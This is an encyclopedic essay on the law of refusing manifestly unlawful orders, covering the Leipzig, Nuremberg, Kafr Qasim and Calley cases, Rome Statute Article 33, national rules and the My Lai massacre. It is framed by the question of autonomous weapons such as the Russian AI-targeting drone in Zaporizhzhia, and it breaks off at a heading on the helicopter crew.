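# Refusal of manifestly unlawful orders by soldiers and by machines

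## What do a soldier's duties to obey and to refuse have to do with autonomous weapons?

A manifestly unlawful order is one that any ordinary soldier would recognize as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Military law requires soldiers to obey their superiors and punishes those who don't, but it also requires them to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. A soldier who obeys such an order can be tried for the resulting crime.

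An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades. More recently, Russia and Ukraine have begun to test drones that use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets on the ground. The law can require a soldier to refuse to fire, but when a machine completes the attack, the last person who can have that duty is whoever switched it on, perhaps many minutes and many kilometres earlier.

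### Why armies insist on obedience

Armies need obedience because they ask people to do things that few would do unprompted, such as walking towards gunfire. They also need it to coordinate attacks. If the artillery has to stop firing at the minute when the infantry starts across a field, a battery commander who pauses to debate the order may kill his own side. A government also controls its army only so far as officers carry out instructions they dislike. Obedience protects civilians too, because an order to cease fire or to leave a village alone works only if tired and angry soldiers follow it. This is one reason why the laws of war (the rules on conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law) rely on command. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), written for the United Nations, cites the old Hague rule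 that a combatant must "be commanded by a person".

A soldier usually knows little about the reasons for an order. A private ordered to mortar a farmhouse may not know that an intercepted radio message placed an enemy headquarters inside it, and the order would sound the same to him if there were no such message. Armies therefore teach soldiers to presume that orders are lawful, and courts presume the same. The US Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, allows the inference that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, unless it is patently illegal. A soldier who disobeys an order covered by this inference does so at his own peril.

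An order usually passes through several people on its way from a general to a rifleman. Each of them fills in detail that the level above left open, and each might refuse. A brigade commander may tell a battalion to clear a town by nightfall. The battalion commander gives each company a street, a captain decides which houses to enter first, and a sergeant points to a window and tells a machine-gunner to fire. A criminal order can therefore start at the top or partway down, such as when the captain tells his men that nobody left in the town counts as a civilian.

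### Three rules about attacks

Three rules of the laws of war govern whom and what an army may attack, and how.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. For example, a crew may fire on a tank but not on the civilian bus behind it.

*Proportionality* applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Levelling a block of flats full of civilians to kill one sniper on the roof would break this rule.

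*Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians. For example, a pilot ordered to destroy a bridge beside a market waits until the stalls close, if the delay would do little harm to the mission.

Some breaches of these three rules are easier to see than others. Anyone can tell that firing on a column of refugees is wrong. But honest officers disagree on whether four dead bystanders are excessive for one destroyed ammunition lorry, and a private seldom has the facts to settle it. The ban on killing prisoners is a separate and simpler rule, because it protects people who have surrendered and involves no weighing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), holds that all three rules presuppose a human judgement about the particular circumstances.

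### Refusal, abstention, intervention, reporting

Accounts of soldiers who resisted an atrocity often treat four different acts as one. Suppose a lieutenant orders a squad to shoot a group of prisoners.

To refuse an order to shoot captives, a soldier must have received the order and understood that the men are captives and that his lieutenant wants them killed. He must know, at least roughly, that shooting captives is forbidden. He must still be able to stop, which he can do before he pulls the trigger but not after a shell has left the barrel. He must also be willing to accept the consequences, which may be his comrades' contempt or a court martial, and in some armies have included death.

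Another soldier quietly abstains by keeping busy behind a lorry or firing over the prisoners' heads. He too must understand what is happening, but he need not know any rule, since disgust is enough. He also runs less risk, because nobody has heard him refuse. But the order still stands, and the prisoners will die if the rest of the squad obeys it.

Intervention means acting to stop others from committing a crime. The person who intervenes may have received no order at all, like the helicopter crew that landed between American troops and villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. He must understand the act, know that it is wrong, and have some power over what other people do, through rank, a weapon, or physically standing in the way. He might even have to fight his own side.

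Reporting means telling a superior, an investigator or a journalist. It usually happens after the killing, so the witness doesn't need the power to stop it. He does have to recognise an offence, find somebody willing to listen, and go on living among the people he has accused. A report can't save prisoners who are already dead, but it may prevent the next massacre or lead to a trial.

These requirements are close to the conditions philosophers set for blame. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on how commanders might stay responsible for autonomous weapons, Devitt (2023) holds people responsible for a decision only if they have the autonomy, knowledge and capability to make it and can foresee its consequences. Coercion removes responsibility, as does an outcome nobody could have foreseen. So anyone a court can fairly blame for obeying is, more or less, someone who could have refused.

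### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, applies force in response to what its sensors detect. It matches the sensor readings to a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. A landmine meets this definition, which does not require AI.

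A remotely piloted weapon differs from an autonomous one because, although it carries no crew, a person watching through its camera chooses the target and fires. Some software searches images or intelligence and proposes targets, which an officer accepts or rejects. Israel's military describes its own data tools this way, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, with analysts identifying targets, authorised officers approving them and commanders deciding whether to strike. It is reasonable to worry about how carefully officers review the proposals, but a person still makes the decision.

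Weapons that lock on to a target are closer to the boundary between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) recounts how a Ukrainian drone lost its link to its operator in November 2025 and then struck a probable Russian tank. The operator had already selected the tank, and the software only steered the drone over the last stretch. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such systems.

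Writers on autonomous weapons often ask whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack, can interrupt it, or has no part in it. Outlook India notes that these labels have no agreed legal standing. It can also be unclear which one applies. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. Its commander can turn it off, which might count as human supervision, but the entry classes the gun as autonomous because it both selects and engages targets. Under the US Defense Department's definition, which Devitt adopts, a weapon that an operator can halt is still autonomous if it can attack without further input. That operator could in principle stop a crime, but *Warfare* adds that humans are far less able to monitor and react than fast defensive systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun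 or Israel's Iron Dome.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) relays the findings of a New York Times investigation into the strike. An operator programs this type of drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As it approaches, software on a small onboard computer searches the camera image for objects that its makers trained it to recognise and selects one as the final target. In Zaporizhzhia the target was probably the propane tanks. The drone missed and hit the wall of a neighbouring building, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

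People, then, sent the drone to the petrol station, and software picked the point to hit. Salon calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomy than that of the V2U, another Russian drone, which was configured to choose and attack targets without an operator after launch. Governments have been negotiating a definition of autonomous weapons in the GGE on LAWS, the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still counts as autonomous when a human sets the parameters of the target. On that reading, the operators supplied the parameters and the software selected a tank, although it could be argued that the petrol station was the target and the software merely aimed.

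The evidence is decent but one-sided. Ukrainian officials and specialists examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed their findings, according to Outlook India. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. Rzeczpospolita notes that this alone would not show that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly a preset route. The computer's contents are stronger evidence. They were not encrypted, so the specialists could read the code, which they say showed what kinds of object the system would recognise and attack. However, the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode, and the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold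 up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this sort of AI targeting. The attack was probably not an isolated trial. A Ukrainian presidential adviser has since spoken of dozens of such drones a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, as UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports.

In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drone AI as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight to match; it does not grasp the situation as an operator does. A propane tank that supplies an army looks much like one that supplies commuters. The ICRC says more generally that whether an ordinary object has become a military target through its use depends on contextual cues, which generalised target profiles handle badly. A soldier with the same picture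 on a screen might have noticed the people nearby, but he might not have turned the drone away.

### A thing that people use

Lawyers treat such a drone much as they treat a rifle. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon is legally a weapon, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. The experts' *Rolling text* states that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That text was still provisional, but a UN transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Existing law applies while states develop an instrument on these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the states that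 belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years on that work, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Criminal law supports the same conclusion. Serious crimes generally require a guilty mind, which *Warfare* notes a machine would lack. The entry describes a hypothetical system with something like moral agency, able to debate the merits of its own actions, but says that none exists. Today's weapons are tools, even when the operator only switches them on. A drone that kills civilians therefore commits no crime and breaks no duty, though the people who built, ordered or launched it may have done both.

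Because a commander cannot know which target an autonomous weapon will strike, the ICRC wants the commander to assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active. A soldier's chance to refuse also comes earlier. He can still decline to launch the weapon, but at that moment there may be no victim in view and nothing he would recognise as a crime.

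Some people have seen machines' obedience as an advantage. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of such machines in 2005, "They don't forget their orders." Heyns repeats a similar remark, that robots do not question their commanders, while warning that states could turn robots on their own populations. A soldier who receives a manifestly unlawful order has a duty to refuse it, and sometimes does, but a machine has no such duty. Do armies that replace soldiers with machines give up a real check on atrocity? If so, could engineers build a machine that refuses, and who should have the power to overrule it?

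## When must a soldier refuse an order?

A soldier must refuse an order if he knows it is criminal or if it is manifestly unlawful. If he obeys such an order, he cannot rely on the superior orders defence, the plea that he is not guilty because he was following a superior's order. Courts took most of the twentieth century to reach this rule, and lawyers still disagree about whether it excuses too much.

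Soldiers had more protection when that century began. Lassa Oppenheim's treatise on international law, published in 1906, stated that when troops broke the laws of war on orders, only their commanders were responsible. According to Maogoto's *The Superior Orders Defence*, Oppenheim then wrote this rule into Britain's military manual of 1912, and the US Army adopted it two years later. Charles Garraway, a British army lawyer, writes in *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (Articles of War, 2024) that people at the time saw soldiers as tools, so blaming a soldier for following orders would have seemed as ridiculous as blaming a gun.

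Older courts had been harsher. In 1474 a tribunal of 28 judges condemned Peter von Hagenbach, the Duke of Burgundy's former governor of Breisach, for murder and rape, although he pleaded that he had followed orders. German law in Oppenheim's day took a middle course. Under the Military Penal Code of 1872, the superior who gave a criminal order was normally solely responsible, but a subordinate was also guilty if he went beyond the order or knew that its purpose was criminal.

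### Two hospital ships

After the First World War, the Allies let Germany's Supreme Court in Leipzig try a few German suspects. In 1921 the court heard two cases about attacks on hospital ships and reached opposite results under the same code.

Karl Neumann, a submarine commander, admitted torpedoing the *Dover Castle* in the Mediterranean in May 1917, but said that the German Admiralty had ordered it. The Admiralty's reason, according to *The Leipzig Trials*, a newspaper dispatch in Papers Past, was that Britain was using hospital ships to carry troops and munitions. The court acquitted Neumann because he had a duty to obey, according to a Reuters message in Papers Past. Maogoto gives a narrower reason, that Neumann believed the order was a lawful reprisal, which is an otherwise illegal act by which a state tries to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Maogoto's account fits the code better,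 because obedience alone did not protect a subordinate who knew that his order aimed at a crime.

The submarine U-86 sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* off Ireland on 27 June 1918, while the ship was returning to England from Canada. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, suspected that the ship was carrying American airmen. He questioned survivors in one of the lifeboats and found no evidence of this. He then sent most of his crew below, keeping on deck a gunner and his two watch officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, and the submarine opened fire on the lifeboats. Only 24 of the 258 people aboard the ship survived. The court concluded that Patzig wanted to leave no witnesses to an illegal sinking.

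Nobody could find Patzig, so the court tried Dithmar and Boldt. It accepted that subordinates need not question their orders and may assume they are legal, except when an order is "universally known to everybody" to be against the law. Dithmar and Boldt were professional naval officers who knew that nobody may kill defenceless people in lifeboats, and they had learned from the questioning who was in these boats. The court convicted both men as accessories to the killings and sentenced each to four years in prison. It treated their habit of obedience as a mitigating circumstance, since refusing a submarine commander would have taken unusual resolve. *War Criminal Escapes*, on Papers Past, reports that Boldt had escaped by November.

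The judges also found that Patzig would have had to give up his plan if his officers had refused to help, because he could no longer have concealed the sinking.

Neumann's order came with a legal justification that he had no way to check, but Dithmar and Boldt, the officers of U-86, could see the facts for themselves.

### Nuremberg rejects the defence

Oppenheim's rule lasted in the British and American manuals until the Second World War. In 1945 the Allies adopted a nearly opposite rule for the trial of the leading Nazis. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter provided that an order from a defendant's government or superior "shall not free him from responsibility", though judges could take the order into account in sentencing.

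The drafters had considered more lenient rules. An Allied subcommittee set up in 1941 would have allowed the defence unless the order was "blatantly illegal". An American draft let the judges decide whether orders were a defence or only reduced the punishment. After the Soviet negotiator, General Iona Nikitchenko, asked whether it was proper to speak of *major* criminals as carrying out a superior's order, the negotiators dropped every mention of a defence. They were thinking of ministers and field marshals, who had written many of the orders themselves.

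The Allies then put almost the same wording into the law for trying less senior Germans, where it fitted less well. American judges softened it by treating the Leipzig question, whether the crime was obvious, as a question about intent. In the Hostage Case, a trial of German generals who had served in south-eastern Europe, they held that a subordinate had no criminal intent if he did not know the order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know. In the High Command case, another trial of generals, they held that an officer who passed an order down the chain was guilty only if the order was obviously criminal or he knew it was criminal. Vallini (2026) notes in *Guidance orders, coercive orders* that the judges in that case declined to convict over the use of prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on it was unclear.

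### The black flag and the man of ordinary sense

An Israeli military court gave the test for manifestly unlawful orders its best-known wording in 1958, when it convicted eight border policemen of shooting Arab villagers who came home to Kafr Qasim after a curfew they had not heard about. The men pleaded that they had been ordered to shoot anyone who broke the curfew. The court replied that unlawfulness flies "like a black flag" above some orders. A soldier is released from obedience only when the illegality is manifest, not when only a lawyer could detect it. The court described manifest illegality as one that strikes the eye and revolts the heart, unless the eye is blind or the heart corrupt.

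The judges meant the duty to refuse to be a small exception. Maogoto quotes the same judgment's principle that military discipline rests on "total and unqualified obedience". The court sorted orders into three groups. A soldier must obey lawful orders. He must also obey orders whose illegality is hidden, and the law will excuse him for doing so. He must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, which are those under the black flag.

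The American version comes from the trial of Lieutenant William Calley, who commanded a platoon at My Lai. In March 1971 a court martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese civilians. Calley testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the company to kill everyone in the village, which Medina denied. The military judge instructed the jury that an order to kill unresisting people in American custody would be illegal, whatever those people had done before. Under his instructions, such an order would excuse Calley unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances.

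Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that this standard was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary intelligence. They said the jury should have been asked whether even a person of the "commonest understanding" would have known the order was illegal. The US Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973. Judge Robert Quinn wrote that the wording made no difference, because even the most ignorant man in the army would have known that he could not kill infants and unarmed villagers who were under guard. Chief Judge William Darden dissented because he thought the more lenient wording was correct and a jury should have had the chance to apply it.

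Both courts judged the accused by what a normal person would have seen, so a man with no conscience could not defend himself by saying that he had felt nothing wrong. The facts in both cases were very clear, so neither court had to decide whether an order is manifestly unlawful if only half of a platoon would find it shocking.

### Article 33, condition by condition

The question came up again in negotiations over the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Some delegations wanted to keep the Nuremberg rule. Others, chiefly the United States, wanted to allow the defence within limits, for the sake of discipline. Under the resulting Article 33, orders do not excuse a crime unless three conditions all hold: the accused was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

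*A legal obligation to obey.* Garraway (1999), in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, explains that neither a moral duty nor the risk of losing one's job meets this condition unless the law also compels obedience. The ICC first ruled on Article 33 in 2024, in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police that the armed group Ansar Dine set up in Timbuktu. The judges dismissed his plea for lack of substance. Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* points out that by considering the plea at all, they implied that an armed group, and not only a state, can create the obligation. This seems right, since a fighter can face punishment for disobedience even if no foreign government recognises his commander.

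The defence requires that the soldier did not know the order was unlawful. The court looks at what that particular soldier knew, so a soldier who knew an order was criminal cannot rely on the fact that most people would have missed it. If a legal adviser and a private receive the same order, and the adviser spots a hidden illegality that the private misses, only the private keeps the defence.

A soldier who sincerely did not know that an order was unlawful still has no defence if its illegality was manifest. Garraway thinks that most of the war crimes in the Statute are so plainly illegal that the defence would never arise, but that it might arise for the use of bullets that expand in the body, which the Statute bans. Few privates know the wounding effects of different ammunition or could tell a banned bullet from a legal one. A private who fires the bullets the quartermaster gave him has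 not done anything that looks criminal, and Garraway would blame whoever issued them.

These conditions make the defence narrow. Dražen Erdemović, who helped to shoot prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995, would not have met two of them, because the order was manifestly illegal and he knew it. He could still plead duress, a separate defence that depends on a threat, such as death for anyone who refuses. Garraway also notes that the Statute does not make clear how much of this the accused must prove.

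Under the second paragraph of Article 33, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. A crime against humanity is an act such as murder or torture that forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. To be guilty, the accused must know about that wider attack, and Vallini argues that anyone who knows this has already recognised the criminality. War crimes can be harder to recognise because the rules of armed conflict permit a great deal of killing. A war crime consists in using too much force or aiming it at the wrong people, so a soldier may have to judge where the permitted violence stops, which an exhausted private with little schooling and seconds to decide may be unable to do.

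Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. Only some war crimes, such as shooting prisoners, are obvious, so judges decide case by case whether an order to commit a war crime was manifestly unlawful.

Fin-Jasper Langmack, the German foreign ministry lawyer who wrote the Al Hassan commentary, describes the second paragraph as a concession to the states that wanted the Nuremberg rule and thinks it has no such logic behind it. Some crimes against humanity, such as severe deprivation of liberty "in violation of fundamental rules of international law", require a complicated legal assessment. A guard told to hold people in a camp may not know whether their detention breaks those rules. Vallini's reasoning is convincing for massacres but much less so for cases like the guard's.

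In Al Hassan the judges narrowed the defence further by holding that it covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist. Langmack objects that helpers may need it more, because an officer who arranges lorries from a distant headquarters often sees less of the crime than the soldier who shoots. The judges also held that an order to commit a war crime is manifestly unlawful whenever the same conduct is also a crime against humanity.

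### Three orders

Three orders illustrate how Article 33 applies. In each case, assume the superior has the legal right to command the soldier, so the condition about an obligation to obey is met.

A private must refuse if his sergeant orders him to shoot six prisoners who have laid down their weapons, even if years of propaganda have convinced him that enemy prisoners have no rights. He might persuade the judges that he did not know the order was unlawful, but the defence of superior orders also requires that the order not be manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, so his defence would still fail.

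A pilot receives an order to bomb a bridge at eleven in the morning, when the market beside it is crowded. The bridge carries enemy supplies and is a lawful target, so the question is whether the attack would be proportionate. The Rome Statute makes such an attack a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be *clearly* excessive compared with the overall military advantage. The pilot can see the stalls but does not know whether an armoured column is due to cross at noon, and his commander may not tell him. The planners may know that no column is coming and that an attack at night would work just as well, but he cannot tell this from the order. He would have the defence of superior orders, but he might not need it, because without that knowledge he has not committed the crime. Waiting for the market to close would be a precaution in attack, but the Statute does not list a failure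 to take precautions as a separate war crime.

An artillery crew receives the coordinates of a farmhouse and a message that an enemy headquarters is inside, but only a family lives there. If everyone up the chain honestly believed the message, there may be no crime to excuse, because the Statute punishes attacks on civilians when the attacker intends to hit civilians. If an intelligence officer invented the headquarters, he is guilty, but the crew are not, because they did not know the order was unlawful and it was not manifestly so. When Garraway defends Article 33, he has in mind soldiers like these, who act in good faith on orders from people who withheld the information that made the orders illegal. They are in much the same position as Neumann.

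The orders to bomb the bridge and shell the farmhouse can become manifestly unlawful if the soldier learns more. If the commander tells the pilot that he chose eleven o'clock to kill shoppers, the pilot has received an order to attack civilians and must refuse. If the artillery crew have a drone overhead and see children playing in an otherwise empty yard, they should at least stop and report what they see. But the law seldom requires soldiers to refuse orders based on bad judgement or bad information, which probably kill the most civilians, because the person who fires rarely knows what is wrong with the order.

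### A duty to refuse, with little protection for refusing

Article 33 sets out when judges may excuse a soldier who obeyed, but the duty to refuse comes from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law states in Rule 154 that every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under Rule 155, a soldier who obeys an order is criminally responsible if he knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so.

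The two rules rest partly on the same evidence. According to the ICRC's commentary, quoted by Takemura (2015) in *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders*, several courts rejected the defence because the accused had a duty to disobey. The commentary also cites military manuals, legislation and official statements from many states. The trial judges in Erdemović's case at the Yugoslavia tribunal also referred to a duty to disobey manifestly illegal orders. Green (1993), in *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict*, had described the duty as customary law before that tribunal gave its first judgment.

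In a teaching file for armed forces, the ICRC states the duty more broadly, telling soldiers to refuse any command they believe to be unlawful. It admits that this is much easier to teach than to do.

The ICRC also tried to protect people who refuse. Its draft for the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, negotiated between 1974 and 1977, contained an Article 77 on orders. The article would have forbidden states to punish anyone for refusing an order that would lead to a grave breach, the term for the most serious violations of the Conventions. It would also have denied the superior orders defence to a soldier who knew, or should have known, that he was committing such a breach. The conference did not adopt the article. Garraway, citing the conference's official record, writes that the final text won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed. Maogoto writes instead that most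 states opposed it out of concern for discipline, but Garraway's account is better documented.

The Protocol therefore has no provision on soldiers who refuse to commit a grave breach. The UN's 2006 convention on enforced disappearance does require states not to punish anyone who refuses an order to make a person disappear. For other orders, a soldier who refuses depends on national law, which generally punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful. He has a good defence if the order was unlawful, but he has to decide on the spot whether it is, months before judges rule on the question. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wrote in the nineteenth century that a court martial may have a soldier shot for disobeying an order and a jury may have him hanged for obeying it.

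### National rules

Most armies draw the line at manifest illegality, but they differ on what a soldier may do about orders that fall short of it.

According to Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, a soldier in the United States may disobey an order only when the act is clearly unlawful. The military trial rules keep the wording from Calley's case, under which the test is whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. American strikes on alleged drug boats brought that passage back into public debate in 2025.

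In Canada, a soldier who disobeys a lawful command can be imprisoned for life. The Supreme Court considered the defence of superior orders in 1994 in the case of Imre Finta, a former Hungarian police captain accused of helping to deport Jews in 1944. The majority described a manifestly unlawful order as one that offends the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person and is obviously and flagrantly wrong. They would also have excused someone who obeyed such an order if he had no moral choice, and they narrowly upheld Finta's acquittal. In 2000 Parliament passed a law on international crimes that largely follows Article 33, but adds that an accused cannot claim he thought an order was lawful if his belief came from information that encouraged or tried to justify inhumane acts against a group. This would prevent the private who believed the propaganda about prisoners from using that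 belief as a defence.

German soldiers may refuse more orders. Under the Soldiers Act, a soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity or that serves no official purpose, such as an order to paint his captain's house. He must refuse an order that would make him commit a crime. If he obeys it, he is guilty only if he recognised that the act was a crime or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew.

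In Italy, a soldier who thinks an order breaks the rules must tell the superior who gave it, with reasons, and must carry it out if the superior confirms it. He then bears no liability if the order turns out to be unlawful. But if an order is manifestly criminal, he must refuse it and report it as soon as possible. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) gives the example of an order to shoot a peaceful passer-by. Italian courts ask whether an average person would immediately see that the order was criminal, and they applied this test to the 1944 massacre of hostages at the Ardeatine Caves near Rome. The duty to object gives a superior the chance to notice a mistake, but it is less useful when the superior intends the crime, because he can repeat the order.

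First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006. He argued that the war was illegal and that taking part would make him a party to war crimes. The military judge ruled that the order to deploy was lawful because the legality of the war was a political question that a court martial could not decide. Watada therefore could not put his main argument to the jury. His trial ended in a mistrial in 2007 over a different issue. A federal judge blocked a second trial because it would have tried him twice for the same offence, and the army discharged him in 2009.

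In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a German major, refused to keep working on a military software project because his superiors could not assure him that it would not support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court cleared him in June 2005. The judges expressed serious doubts that the war was legal, but they did not need to find that the order was criminal. They relied on the freedom of conscience in Germany's constitution, which protected Pfaff because he had reached a serious moral decision that he could not act against.

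Watada had to prove that his order was unlawful and could not get the question heard, whereas Pfaff only had to show that his conscience forbade him to obey. Neither man's order was manifestly unlawful in the courts' sense, since boarding a plane and writing software are not crimes on their face. Takemura argues that a right like Pfaff's should be recognized more widely, because if the law allows soldiers almost no excuse for obeying, it should give them a stronger human right to refuse to take part in particular wars. Armies have reason to resist this, since a government could not count on its troops in any war that many of them thought wrong.

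### Does the rule excuse too much?

Paola Gaeta, an international criminal lawyer, objected in 1999 that Article 33 of the Rome Statute departed from customary law. The tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo, and later those for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, had all ruled out the defence of superior orders completely. National laws often allowed it when an order was not manifestly unlawful, but in her view they did not change the stricter international rule for international crimes. She also thought the exception pointless, because the war crimes in the Statute are so clear that no soldier could reasonably think an order to commit one was lawful.

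Garraway replies that the negotiators inherited a dispute that had lasted almost a century, so there was no settled custom to depart from. The Nuremberg rule was made for the most senior leaders, whereas the ICC can also try a private. He doubts that Article 33 would have changed the outcome of the cases decided under the Nuremberg wording. Vallini goes further and argues that courts had taken much the same approach as Article 33 all along. Prosecutors at the later Nuremberg trials quoted the *Llandovery Castle* judgment with approval, and the few defendants courts excused were generally low-ranking and accused of less obvious war crimes.

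Some later practice supports Gaeta. Takemura points out that the statutes of the courts for Sierra Leone, Cambodia and Lebanon, all adopted after the Rome Statute, kept the Nuremberg wording. But the ICRC's Rule 155 makes a soldier guilty only if he knew or should have known that the order was unlawful, which is closer to Article 33. The dispute probably matters more for legal theory than for verdicts. An accused who honestly and understandably did not realise he was taking part in a crime will often lack criminal intent anyway, and one who shot prisoners has no defence under either rule.

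Mark Osiel, an American legal scholar, raised a more practical objection in *Obeying Orders* (1998). He argued that under the manifest illegality rule, soldiers should resolve every doubt in favour of obedience. Since many criminal orders are not obviously criminal at the time, soldiers will obey most unlawful orders, and the law will excuse them. He preferred a test of whether the soldier's mistake was reasonable. Under that test, a soldier who had good grounds for suspicion but obeyed without asking questions could be guilty even if the order was not manifestly unlawful.

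Social psychology strengthens this objection. Vallini, drawing on the criminologist Alette Smeulers, describes how an order can make a crime seem normal. It gives clear instructions in a frightening situation, often in euphemisms, and lets the soldier feel that someone else is responsible. People who have taken part in violence for weeks may stop noticing what would have disgusted them at first. The illegality of the orders may have been much less obvious to the policemen at Kafr Qasim or the soldiers at My Lai than to their judges.

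Supporters of the present rule answer that a private cannot investigate his orders. Hersch Lauterpacht, who took over editing Oppenheim's treatise, wrote that nobody can expect soldiers under war discipline to weigh the legal merits of an order scrupulously. Supporters also argue that a reasonableness test would leave a soldier less sure of his legal position, and he might refuse lawful orders that his comrades' lives depend on. Excusing the private still leaves the commander who knew the facts guilty.

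Osiel's proposal would probably make little difference to the artillery crew who shelled the farmhouse, because they made a reasonable mistake in believing a plausible message. It would more likely affect the pilot who could see the market and never asked why the attack had to happen at eleven.

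## What happened when soldiers refused or intervened?

The effect of a refusal depended largely on what the person who refused controlled, and ranged from sparing whole villages to changing nothing. The fullest evidence comes from the massacre at My Lai on 16 March 1968, because the US Army questioned most of the witnesses and members of the helicopter crew that intervened described the day for decades afterwards. Lieutenant General William Peers led the army's inquiry in 1969 and 1970, and Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* reproduces long extracts from his findings.

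### The orders for My Lai

My Lai was one of several hamlets in the village of Son My. Task Force Barker, a temporary unit of three infantry companies under Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, expected to find a battalion of communist Viet Cong guerrillas there. On the day before the attack, Barker's staff told the company commanders that most of the villagers supported the Viet Cong and that most civilians would leave for market by seven in the morning. Barker ordered at least one company to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the food. Nobody wrote the plan down or said what to do about civilians who stayed at home.

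Captain Medina, whose C Company was to enter My Lai, then briefed his men. The inquiry found that he embellished Barker's orders and added a motive of revenge. The men came away believing they would meet only the enemy and were to destroy them. According to The Nation, Sergeant Charles West, a squad leader, recalled an order to destroy My Lai "and everything in it", and another squad leader recalled Medina saying he had orders to kill everybody there.

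The inquiry blamed the massacre mainly on these orders, which each level of command embellished before passing them down. A private could have taken them as orders to fight a battalion, at least until he reached the hamlet and saw who lived there.

### The morning of 16 March

Artillery shelled the landing zone and part of My Lai for about five minutes starting at 7:24, and the first helicopters landed C Company at 7:30. The company met no resistance that day.

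At about 7:50 two platoons entered the hamlet side by side. The 2nd Platoon, under Lieutenant Stephen Brooks, took no prisoners. Its men threw grenades into the villagers' shelters and shot people who came out when called, killing between 50 and 100 in about forty minutes. The 1st Platoon, under Lieutenant Calley, killed many villagers on its way through but also rounded up two groups. Its men shot one group of 20 to 50 in the rice fields south of the hamlet before 9:00. Within the next 15 minutes they shot the other group, of at least 70, in a ditch to the east. The 3rd Platoon followed, burning houses and killing some of the wounded.

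Between 9:15 and 9:30 Medina ordered the 2nd Platoon to stop the killing. The platoon had moved to a neighbouring hamlet, Binh Tay, where its men had raped several women and fired grenades into a circle of squatting women and children. The soldiers obeyed at once, and the 50 or 60 villagers still alive there walked away unharmed. The other two platoons went on killing until at least 10:15, and the inquiry could not establish whether they had received the same order. Barker and his superior, Colonel Oran Henderson, both flew over the area during the morning. Since the 2nd Platoon obeyed immediately, an officer who had sent every platoon that order at eight o'clock could probably have saved more people than anyone did that day.

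### The helicopter crew

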